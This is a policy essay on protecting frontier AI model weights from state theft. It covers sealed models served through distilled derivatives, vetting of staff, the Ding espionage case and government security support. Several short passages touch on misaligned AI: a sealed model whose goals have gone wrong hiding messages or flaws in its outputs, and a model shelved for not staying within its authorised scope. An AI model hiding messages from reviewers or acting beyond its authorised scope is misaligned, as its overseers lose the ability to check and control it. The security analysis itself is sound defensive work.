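Training one model on another's answers is a form of distillation, which is best known as a way of copying a competitor's model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how outsiders do it. They send carefully chosen prompts to a powerful model, the teacher, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the answers. The student gradually learns to imitate the teacher's mathematical reasoning, for example, without anyone writing training examples by hand. A developer can do the same with its own model, and can also record the probability that the teacher gave to each possible next token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* advises developers to hide these probabilities from customers.

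With a sealed teacher, the process would run roughly like this:

1. Staff assemble prompts that cover the work customers want done, and the sealed model answers them inside the enclave.
2. Software checks the answers as they leave, and people read a sample. They look for hidden messages, research secrets and anything the derivative shouldn't learn, such as how to write a working cyberattack.
3. The developer trains the derivative on the wider air-gapped network, outside the enclave.
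4. Two people approve the export of the finished derivative, which travels to the cloud sites on an encrypted drive.

Training the derivative in a commercial cloud would be easier, but the training data would then be stored there too. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists a protected model's outputs among the assets to defend, because anyone who has them can use them to distil their own model.

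The check in the second step must cover a lot of text. Ten billion tokens of answers, a hypothetical but plausible amount for fine-tuning, would take up 20 gigabytes and cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in about 44 hours. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 250 years to read them, so software would do nearly all the checking. A trillion tokens would fill 2 terabytes, twice the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. That is too much to send under the Task Force's cap on outbound data, so the developer would have to move it on drives large enough to hold the model's weights.

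Software may also miss a well-hidden flaw. If an attacker has tampered with a sealed model, or the model's own goals have gone wrong, the text it writes is as hard to screen as incoming data.

The exported file needs its own check. A derivative with 100 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 100 gigabytes. At the compression factors that Brown and colleagues found, a stolen copy of the trillion-parameter original could shrink to between 20 and 125 gigabytes, so file size wouldn't show which model was on the drive. The training program could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished derivative, and staff at both ends could check the drive against it.

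A developer that seals its strongest model still keeps several copies of it, but only in a few guarded rooms. The smaller model derived from it needs enough copies to meet demand. If customers wanted 100 million tokens a second and each group of chips produced 10,000 (both figures are invented), the developer would need 10,000 copies, spread over its own sites and its partners'.

### Who has proposed it

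Several people have suggested parts of this arrangement, for different reasons. The Task Force suggested having weaker models carry out a sealed model's experiment plans. This divides the work in the same way, but all the models stay behind the air gap and none serves the public.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on company policy, proposes "differential security", in which developers would identify internal models that pose more risk than their best public one and protect those models more strongly by default. The essay puts frontier developers at roughly SL3 and argues that security for the riskier internal models should at least withstand an OC4 attacker. Companies could try stricter rules on a few models before extending them to everything. The proposal is a sensible first step, but a developer that met only that minimum would still be exposed to an OC5 operation.

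The fullest description of this arrangement is one PhD student's prediction in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. The student expected developers to train a large base model and not release it, partly because serving it would be uneconomic and partly because a release "risks distillation". The developers would then distil it themselves into the cheaper models they sell.

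Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, ten expected developers to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as company culture or government action. The most common reasons for withholding these models were competitive advantage, in 12 transcripts, and a shortage of computing power, in ten. Only six transcripts mentioned security or the spread of capabilities. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the proportions mean little outside this group. The reasons are more useful because they suggest that developers might withhold their best models without any security plan. A model kept inside a company for commercial reasons is still on the company's ordinary network, where a spy can reach it.

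### Serving customers from inside

Deploying smaller models would be unnecessary if customers could safely use the sealed model itself. Thiergart left open whether inference could continue at all at SL5.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a partial answer. It describes purpose-built SL5 sites that would run finished models using proven technologies available today. The design splits the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would mathematically verify the protocols that carry data between the parts. This differs markedly from RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. However, the task is narrower, because a site that only runs finished models avoids the constant changes of a research network.

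The design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next steps are detailed design and prototyping, so the claim that such a site could be built today has yet to be demonstrated. The answer to Thiergart's question therefore seems to depend on the customer. A government agency with a few thousand users could plausibly use a sealed model.

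A public service with a hypothetical demand of 100 million tokens a second would need 1.6 gigabits a second of outbound bandwidth for its answers alone. A connection that fast could carry out the full terabyte of weights in 83 minutes. Splitting the service across many sites would reduce the bandwidth needed at each one but leave more sites to guard. Until someone finds a better method, a developer that wants SL5 for its best model has to serve the public with a different model.

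### What withholding would cost

Frontier developers depend on selling access to their best models, and the people Field and colleagues interviewed cited financial pressure more than any other argument for public release. A startup founder said that developers "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. A researcher at a frontier developer thought companies would gain more by selling to other industries than by automating those industries themselves, because they know much less about fields other than AI. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, and a company would probably struggle to justify that figure if it used its best product only in-house.

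*Beware delaying public deployment* considers a related strategy, in which developers keep a wide gap between internal and public models so that defenders have better AI than attackers. It concludes that this might be the best protection against catastrophic misuse but would be "quite costly economically". One online sceptic guessed that withdrawing weights from internet-connected data centres would cost a developer 99 per cent of its income. The sceptic assumed that the consumer product would shut down, but a derivative would keep it running, so the developer would lose only the difference between what customers pay for the best model and what they pay for the next one down.

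For much everyday work, that difference may now be small. OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to Astra, its flagship, at about a fifth of the cost, and Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work. These are sellers' claims about their own products. At most, they show that a developer can have two models close in quality and far apart in cost, not that either company made the cheaper model by distilling the more expensive one.

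A smaller model can earn as much per job as a larger one. Suppose a job sells for $100 on the larger model and costs $50 to run. If the smaller model costs a fifth as much to run, the developer needs to charge only $60 to make the same $50. The developer earns less if competitors force the price below $60 or if the smaller model can't do the job. A model that can do "most work" still can't do the hardest jobs, for which customers probably pay the largest premium.

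Withholding the larger model would also free chips for research. One interviewee suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If that were right, using the chips in the enclave would return ten times their cost, which would be almost enough reason to withhold the model even without the security benefit. The Task Force makes a similar assumption about developers that are close to automating their research. But the figure is one researcher's illustration, and faster research doesn't earn a supplier money until it leads to something it can sell.

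### Models that developers have held back

Developers have often delayed or restricted models, but rarely because they feared theft. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before releasing GPT-4.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats the model as evidence of how fast offensive cyber capabilities are advancing, and does not report Anthropic saying that it restricted access to protect the weights. An unauthorised group reportedly reached the model on launch day through an outside contractor's access. Nobody reported a theft of the weights, but people who can query a model can collect its answers for distillation. Limiting the number of customers reduces this risk, but only keeping the model from all outside users removes it.

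A derivative can need more protection than the model it came from, though the reverse is usual. OpenAI made GPT-5.4 Cyber and GPT-5.5 Cyber from general models and gave them fewer restrictions, and it also trained GPT-5.4 Cyber to be more capable in cybersecurity. It offers both to vetted defenders, while the public uses the ordinary versions. Anyone who stole one would have less trouble with the safeguards, because OpenAI has already relaxed them.

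GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of withholding. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The reported concern was the model's behaviour, not theft of its weights. Shelving the release also doesn't seal the model, since the weights stay wherever the company's researchers were using them.

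OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to a policy on theft. It requires additional safety and security controls during development for any model that has reached, or is likely to reach, "Critical" capability, even if OpenAI never releases it. According to the essay, the details of these controls are vague or missing. These cases show that a developer can afford to hold back a model, at least for a while, when it fears harm to others or embarrassment to itself. None of them shows a developer giving up sales to keep a state from stealing weights.

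### What a thief would get from the derivative

Suppose a rival state is 12 months behind the sealed model, and the deployed derivative is three months behind it. Stealing the derivative would close nine months of the gap, so sealing would protect only a quarter of the developer's lead. If the derivative were nine months behind, sealing would protect three quarters of the lead, but customers would be paying for a model nine months out of date. The developer can't protect more of its lead this way without making its product worse. Pairs of sealed and deployed models that are nearly equal in capability, like those that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, would satisfy customers but leave little for the enclave to protect.

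The calculation treats capability as a single quantity, which favours the sceptics. A derivative could be excellent at drafting contracts and poor at designing AI experiments if the developer left research methods out of the training data. Stealing it would then give a rival little help in catching up. Some skills are harder to separate from AI research than others. One frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that a model very good at coding is already close to being very good at AI research. Customers also pay for coding ability, so the developer would have to weaken a valuable part of the product to protect its lead.

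The case for sealing is stronger if a small difference in quality can have large effects. The same researcher believes that AI has to reach a "bootstrapping level", at which a model can judge its own answers well enough to improve without waiting for people. If that threshold exists, a model just above it could transform a research programme while one just below it was only useful, and selling the weaker model would give away much less than test scores suggested. Another frontier researcher in the study expected gradual change without a threshold. Nobody has settled which of them is right, and a developer relying on a threshold would have to know where it was before releasing anything.

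A state that stole the derivative could also train it further with its own chips and researchers, and recover some of what the developer had left out. Developers could test for this before relying on the gap between the sealed model and the derivative. They could give an outside team the derivative's weights inside the secure network, with a fixed number of chips and several months, and measure how much of the sealed model's research ability the team recovered.

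Anyone with an account can distil a derivative without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that large-scale access can gradually reproduce most of a model's behaviour, and that preventing this requires entirely different defences from those against weight theft. Keeping the original sealed does help, because outsiders can query only the derivative, which is already an imperfect copy.

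### Less outside scrutiny

Fewer outsiders test a model that never leaves the enclave. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies might run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than public ones and assess them less thoroughly. If so, they would tend to discover problems only after something failed. The paper calls this speculative because outsiders know little about how companies govern internal use. An interviewee from a non-profit also told Field and colleagues that internal-only deployment was a major risk because "there's just less information".

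The developer might not have a full list of what to seal. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that companies keep versions of their models without safeguards for testing, and others that researchers have deliberately trained to behave badly to study the behaviour. Some of these are derivatives of public models, and a company may never evaluate them because it never intends to sell them. The essay recommends an inventory of every internal model and an automatic process to decide which need a full assessment. In the sealed arrangement, that assessment would also have to cover any derivative before it left the secure network.

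A government partner could do some of the outside testers' work, since its staff might already have clearance to enter the enclave. If the agency also used the sealed model for its own work, it would have a reason to overlook problems that might interrupt that work, so the testers would need to answer to someone other than the officials who use the model.

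## Whether staff can be vetted closely enough

Even the most isolated enclave needs staff to repair servers, approve software and carry drives between sites, and a limit on outbound data doesn't stop any of them from leaving with a memory card. If a state can't get through the network, it can bribe an employee or get its own candidate hired, and the developer's remaining defence is to identify that person before they take the weights.

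### One insider at Google

According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department's list doesn't include model weights. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

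While he was copying the files, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company in China. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he told Google about neither. They also said an intern used Ding's identity card while Ding was in China to make it look as if he was at the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret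 theft* reports.

NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than 12 months in prison, still above the standard range of zero to six months. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* adds that he was ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

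Ding's case is weak evidence about state espionage because the court found too little proof that he meant to help a state. It is better evidence about how far an untrained thief can get. Aschenbrenner counts the threat of prison among governments' advantages over companies, but a sentence of under a year is a mild threat to someone who hopes to start a company with what he stole.

Several SL5 measures would have hindered Ding. An air-gapped network has no route to a personal cloud account. Red Zone entrances require more than one proof of identity, so lending someone a badge wouldn't work.

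Screening Ding before he was hired would probably have achieved little, because the thefts began three years after he joined. Repeated screening might have done better. NDTV Profit dates his uploads from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, a little over 11 months. If a company rescreened staff every 18 months, at times unrelated to the theft, there would be a 63 per cent chance of a check during the uploads. With a check every 13 months, the chance would be 88 per cent. The investigator would still have to discover the business that Ding was hiding. If a thief needed only three days to steal a weight file, the chance of a 13-monthly check falling within those days would be less than 1 per cent. Rescreening can therefore catch a slow thief, or an employee whom a spy is still cultivating, but only monitoring can catch a quick theft.

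### Two routes to a trusted employee

The March 2026 draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* described a private vetting scheme and left open whether developers would also need government help. *Personnel Screening*, in the SL5 Task Force's web edition, describes two vetting routes, both still in development.

On the first route, government agencies use their existing powers to investigate staff and decide who is trustworthy. The Task Force thinks this gives the strongest assurance, but a government has to agree to it and may need new legal authority. On the second route, the company sorts its staff into five Sensitivity Levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5) by the access they have. It can do this alone, though the Task Force says government information would help greatly.

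| Level | How the company checks and monitors | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background questionnaire, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | A standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same questionnaire, with closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and referees as well | Notice of travel, and two-person approval for critical work |
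| SenL-5, for people with custody of weights | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose behaviour triggers an alert. The questionnaire is modelled on the SF-86, the US security clearance form, but the company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use.

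Ding almost completely violated the spirit of the SenL-3 rules on foreign contacts and second jobs. But those rules rely on employees to report themselves, so they mostly give a company grounds to dismiss someone it has already caught.

The NIST catalogue on which the Standard builds advises employers to use personnel records too, because grievances and quarrels with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. This can help employers spot an angry employee, but a trained agent would avoid such quarrels, and a state that plans years ahead can give its candidate a clean history. The Task Force cites the limits of private vetting as a reason for its two-person rule on weights.

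### What a security clearance adds

The US government's process has up to six steps, which Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, describe for applicants:

1. An employer makes a conditional job offer, and a government agency sponsors the applicant.
2. The applicant completes the questionnaire and, if necessary, gives fingerprints.
3. The agency checks credit, identity, citizenship and law-enforcement databases. Some agencies then grant an interim clearance.
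4. An investigator verifies the answers, collects records and interviews the applicant and people who know them.
5. An official called an adjudicator decides whether the applicant is eligible.
6. Automated checks continue for as long as the person stays in the job.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out more than 95 per cent of the background investigations. Adjudicators then apply 13 guidelines, listed in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, on matters including allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, finances, drug use, criminal conduct, and past handling of protected information. They weigh a person's whole history, and a single lapse does not necessarily disqualify someone. Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph test.

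A company would find the automated checks hardest to copy. The government used to reinvestigate people every five to ten years. It now regularly compares everyone it has vetted with records in seven categories, including terrorism, foreign travel and suspicious financial activity, and asks for a new questionnaire every five years. A company following the Task Force's scheme would question its staff more often but would have access to much less information. A check of travel records can pick up a trip like Ding's to China in 2022 even when the traveller doesn't mention it.

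Few AI researchers could simply apply for a security clearance. An applicant has to be a US citizen, and an agency has to sponsor them for a job that requires classified information. A developer's weights are not normally classified, so the company would need a classified contract or a change in the law. The government also vets some people who never see classified material, for "public trust" positions, but they have to be working for the government or on its behalf.

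Walsh and colleagues don't estimate how many days vetting takes, but they say adjudication can be fairly quick for a low-risk job and may take longer for one that needs a clearance, because the investigation is deeper. If clearances took eight months, for example, they would exceed the six months the Task Force allows for activating SL5, and a developer would have to start vetting before deciding to activate it. Interim clearances would shorten the wait, but only by letting people in after the database checks and before anyone had interviewed them.

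### Foreign staff and California law

A citizenship rule would exclude many of the people who build the models. As of July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the US were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites this figure to argue against exclusion. It also reports that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

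The 70 per cent figure overstates how many people a clearance requirement would rule out, because it includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Developers don't publish the citizenship of their staff, so outsiders can't work out what share of any one company's staff are non-citizens. The estimate a senior researcher gave Harris and Harris was also about national origin rather than citizenship.

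The private route has no citizenship rule, but it doesn't solve the problem either. The SL5 Task Force says in *Open Questions* that it doesn't know how to screen non-US citizens, or staff in foreign offices, to an equivalent standard. A company can check an American's court and credit records fairly easily, but it may get little information from a country whose government controls the records and is also the suspected attacker.

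Employment law is another obstacle. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies to background reports that employers buy from outside investigators. The employer has to tell the person being investigated in writing what the inquiry covers, get their written permission, and let them request a copy of the report.

That protects applicants from false reports but also lets a spy learn what the investigator has found. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can keep companies from running foreign-influence checks at all. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few defined jobs. Either change would leave an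 innocent applicant unable to see or correct a mistake. Applicants for clearances may have a right of appeal, and either change would need a similar right to be fair.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government briefly tried something close to exclusion. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, anywhere in the world or to any foreign person, including one inside the United States.

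Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. It also had to stop its own foreign employees from using them. After about two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access.

Just Security's account of these events also cites reporting by The Information that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at American developers from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that month. The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement only for those two models, so it could impose one on another company's next release. A week before the letter, a presidential memorandum had offered companies help vetting their staff.

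The episode shows how disruptive a rule based on nationality is when a company has no system for applying one. Every customer lost the models, Americans included, because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. The episode shows much less about whether such rules drive researchers away, because eighteen days is too short for them to emigrate and the article reports no resignations. The article argues that lasting exclusion would push researchers towards China and other competitors, which is plausible but a prediction.

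The rule was also poorly suited to the insider threat. US export law does not normally count permanent residents as foreign persons, and Ding had been a permanent resident since 2021. A licence requirement of this kind would have locked out thousands of customers without removing his access. A clearance requirement would have stopped him because he wasn't a citizen, but neither rule protects against an American who takes a bribe.

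### Access plans graded by risk

Just Security proposes a middle course that other industries have used for decades, the technology control plan, which sets out who may see what and under which conditions. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, and defence contractors, chip makers and universities use these plans to manage such exports. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

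Applied to a frontier developer, the plan would have roughly three grades:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or test models for help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks, and criteria adapted from the 13 clearance guidelines.

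US arms export rules offer a model for the questions about contacts. In some cases they let a company share controlled data with foreign employees if it screens them for regular travel to certain countries, business or financial ties there, and continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. Instead of being screened, employees can hold a clearance from the government of the country where the employer operates.

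Developers would also have to log employees' prompts and the models' responses, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Some staff would still need individual licences and could not do the controlled work until they got them. The policy under the arms rules is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so a developer might have to keep them off some weapons tests altogether.

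Ding's case is a useful test of these grades. He travelled to China, attended investor meetings and ran a company there, so a truthful answer to almost any of the questions would have exposed him. But he was hiding all of this, and under a plan written only for export compliance he might not have had to answer, because he was a permanent resident. A developer can close that gap by asking the same questions of everyone at a given grade, including citizens. The Task Force's five levels already work this way.

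The plan is weaker against a top-tier state. It is designed to find people whose ties might tempt them to leak information, but an OC5 service can choose a candidate without visible ties or pressure an employee who passed every check. Grading also fails if the company uses the wrong criterion, such as job title. A junior administrator who maintains the list of approved chips might then get only the lightest check, but could release the weights to the wrong machine without opening the file.

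### How few people need to touch the weights

Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research are all run by programs that need the raw weights. Researchers can't code interactively inside a weight enclave, so they never open the weights file themselves. The people who could take the weights are those who manage the machines, the keys and the list of approved programs.

The numbers below are a rough estimate for one enclave. Two people have to be present at all hours. A week has 168 hours and each person works about 35 of them, so filling both posts takes ten people. The other figures are guesses.

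| Role | What the person could do | People |
|---|---|---|
| Staff present around the clock | Reach the running machines | 10 |
| Technicians and escorts | Open servers and replace parts | 8 |
| Reviewers who sign code | Approve a program that leaks weights | 10 |
| Administrators of keys and approved chips | Release a key to the wrong machine | 6 |
| Couriers | Copy or swap an encrypted drive | 4 |

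That makes 38, or about 40. A developer with three enclaves could share the reviewers and key administrators across all three but would have to fill the other roles at each site, so it would need about 80 in total.

The March draft could push the number far higher. Its escort rule covers every Red Zone, including offices that connect to the protected network, so an ordinary researcher at a desk in San Francisco would need either the highest level of vetting or a constant escort. With 1,000 researchers at work and one escort for every ten, the company would need 100 escorts on duty at once. The web edition describes vetting for unescorted access to weight enclaves, which is narrower and more practical. But it would leave researchers' knowledge, the kind of secret Ding took, less protected.

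The size of the group matters because each extra person gives the attacker another chance. Suppose that each person has a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of working for a hostile state at some point in two years, and that these chances are independent.

| People with access | At least one works for the attacker | At least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 6% |
| 80 | 55% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain |

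Without a two-person rule, even 40 people would be too many, since the informal definition of state-proof allows only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of theft by any method. With the rule, 40 people fit within that allowance, and 80 would use up nearly all of it. The last column overstates the danger because two traitors must also hold jobs that let them complete a theft together, but it also understates the danger because a state that has recruited one employee will ask that person whom to approach next. The Task Force's rule is also weaker than it sounds, since only one of the two people approving an operation has to be SenL-5.

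Cutting the group from 80 to 40 reduces the chance of at least two traitors from 19 to 6 per cent. Keeping all 80 but halving each person's risk of being a traitor through better vetting has almost the same effect. A developer can shrink the group without anyone's permission by combining roles, closing an enclave or automating repairs, but it may need a government's help to improve vetting.

Having few staff to vet also makes thorough checks practical. For example, if a screening method caught 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest people, it would flag about three people in a group of 40 that included one spy, and investigators could spend months on each. It would flag about 100 in a group of 2,000, and the company would be tempted to clear them quickly.

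A government could find out how much its own investigations add by vetting the same 40 people after the company had passed them. If its investigators rejected several, that would cast serious doubt on relying on private vetting. If they rejected none, the company's checks might be good, or both sets of checks might have missed the same well-prepared agent.

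## What only governments can supply, and whether they protect assets better than technology companies

AI developers have begun hiring people with government security experience. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Financial Times's findings. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, made an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years its head of corporate security, and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

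Former officers know how foreign services work, but they no longer have the government's files or legal powers. Apart from the anti-tamper technology that the US has withheld, a developer still can't buy five things: current secret intelligence, a counterintelligence investigation, a mock attack by a state's own hackers, the highest grade of encryption, and an official inspector's approval of its buildings. The government's own breaches give reason to doubt the common assumption among advocates of state control that having all of these also makes it good at protecting assets. Technology companies have a poor record too.

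### Warnings about attackers

An agency that intercepts a foreign service's messages may learn which companies the service is after and how it plans to get in. The agency can't hand over the intercept, because a leak would show the foreign service how it had been overheard. It can write a "tearline" instead, a short version that omits anything pointing to the source. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, describe how one might travel, using the example of a campaign of fake emails aimed at AI developers:

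1. Intelligence analysts write the tearline and send it to a single lead agency.
2. The lead agency passes it to the developers' security teams.
3. Each team searches its own systems for the signs described and reports back, even if it finds nothing.
4. The lead agency combines the replies, removes the companies' names and returns the results to the analysts.
5. The analysts send further details to the developers that found something.

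The third step is easy to neglect. If four developers find nothing and the fifth finds an intruder, the analysts learn something about the attacker's aim that they couldn't have learned from the intercept.

Real exchanges often fall short of this. People interviewed by Mitch and colleagues said that government information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies are confused by the number of agencies they might contact. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which only 15 to 18 per cent of security staff who used threat intelligence named a government programme as their main source. They also warn that a team with more reports than it can read may miss an important one.

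One industry expert complained that agencies concentrate on tactical data, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses, which companies can often get elsewhere. The expert said agencies share too little strategic intelligence, such as how much effort a state is putting into stealing frontier models. Strategic intelligence would be much more useful for SL5. A developer that keeps SL5 ready but switched off has to decide when to activate it, and the best reason would be a credible warning that a top-tier state had made stealing the developer's weights a priority.

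If a developer's staff had security clearances, agencies could share more detail about attacks with them. But the staff could read it only in a SCIF and couldn't repeat it to uncleared colleagues, who might include the engineers who run the servers.

ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes a joint warning about distillation that the NSA, FBI and CISA published in September 2026. The agencies named six Chinese companies, explained how the companies hid the origin of their requests, and advised developers to watch for unusual accounts and share information with cloud providers. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

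This is a good example of usable intelligence, because a developer can see suspicious accounts on its own service but not on a competitor's. But the public warning came late. The agencies dated the activity to late 2024 at the latest, almost two years earlier, although they may have briefed developers privately before the warning. It also concerned copying through a public service, which is much easier to observe than a spy inside a company. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

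### Finding the spy

A company that suspects an employee can search its own systems, ask questions and dismiss the person. If the employee was working for a foreign intelligence service, dismissal ends that theft but leaves the service free to approach someone else. With a court's permission, the FBI can read the suspect's private messages and bank records. It can also follow the suspect to a meeting, check whether the person they meet is a known foreign intelligence officer, and leave the suspect in place until it has identified everyone involved.

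Investigators who want to catch the handler have a reason to let the employee continue, but waiting is risky because a thief can carry model weights on a memory card. The developer therefore wants to cut off access that day. Investigators and the developer would need to agree beforehand on how to remove an employee's access to the real weights without alerting them, for example by switching that person to a dummy model.

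In autumn 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The device was concealed in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as a sign of how far people will go, but did not say that a state was behind it. If the allegations are true, an employee with ordinary access got a microphone into a room where executives discussed research and product plans, at a company that had already hired former intelligence officers.

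Governments can also check names against secret lists. Mitch and colleagues suggest that developers could submit the names of people seeking sensitive jobs and get back a pass or fail. American chemical plants once had to have names checked against the government's terrorist watchlist, and the programme found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Such checks would be less effective against an OC5 service, which can pick someone who is not on any list. Governments might do better against impostors, because they can compare an applicant's documents with their own passport and visa records. Anthropic told investors before its November 2026 stock market listing that people using false identities had applied to it for jobs.

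Nevo also wants a clear procedure for employees who receive threats. If a foreign intelligence service threatens an employee's relatives, the employee may be afraid to tell a manager, because they would probably lose access to their work. An official contact outside the company would reduce that fear, if the employee trusted the agency to help and not simply report back to the employer.

### Attacking the developer first

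Developers already pay outside specialists to break into their systems, and some of these testers will also try to enter the developers' buildings. But commercial testers lack a stock of undisclosed software flaws and secret knowledge of how particular states operate. Mitch and colleagues explain that the military's testing programme uses classified reports to imitate the methods of countries such as China and Russia. Government testers also have experience with isolated networks that hold classified material, which few commercial firms can offer.

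Government exercises can also run longer than commercial ones, which usually last two to three months. A CISA team spent eight months on one civilian agency, including nearly 200 days testing its defences while posing as a foreign state. A long exercise is closer to a real operation, in which an intruder can wait quietly for someone to make a mistake.

Government agencies have a conflict of interest when they test a developer's security using undisclosed software flaws. The developer's monitoring may record the flaw, and the developer will want the software maker to fix it. The agency then loses a tool that it may be using against foreign governments. Agencies would probably hold back their best flaws, so even a government exercise would be somewhat weaker than a real OC5 operation.

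There may also be too few testers. Government teams struggle to recruit and keep staff, the armed forces already want more of their time than is available, and CISA's team shrank in early 2025. Nevo's plan calls for an exercise every quarter. If it covered five developers and each exercise took eight months, as CISA's did, the government would need more than 13 teams working all year. Shorter exercises would require fewer teams but give up one of the main advantages government testers have over commercial ones.

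Developers also have reasons to refuse. Government testers might see trade secrets and customers' data, and a bad result might lead to new rules. Mitch and colleagues propose starting with a "purple team", in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders and show them each technique. This builds trust and teaches the defenders a lot, but it doesn't measure whether they would have noticed the attack, because they know it is happening.

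### Encryption and official approval

The NSA assesses the design of its Type 1 devices and controls who may have them and their keys. Users have to account for every item and report losses. An AI developer would need a government sponsor to use the devices.

Type 1 devices may add less protection than their reputation suggests. The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets agencies protect secret data with two independent layers of approved commercial products, and the SL5 Task Force's rule of two encryption devices in a row follows the same idea. Developers can buy similar products, so they mainly lack the NSA's review of the complete design. The NSA could provide that review without lending out Type 1 devices, and the review would help answer the Task Force's question about whether commercial encryption is good enough.

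SCIF accreditation also works through a sponsor. The builder submits security plans before construction, and an official from the sponsoring agency approves the finished room after checking the walls, doors, alarms and protection against stray emissions. The official can later withdraw that approval. Under the SL5 Task Force's draft, the developer's own security chief or site manager signs instead, and the Task Force doesn't know how much assurance that provides. The two people may have the same technical knowledge, but only the developer's employee would have to justify a delayed training run to the chief executive.

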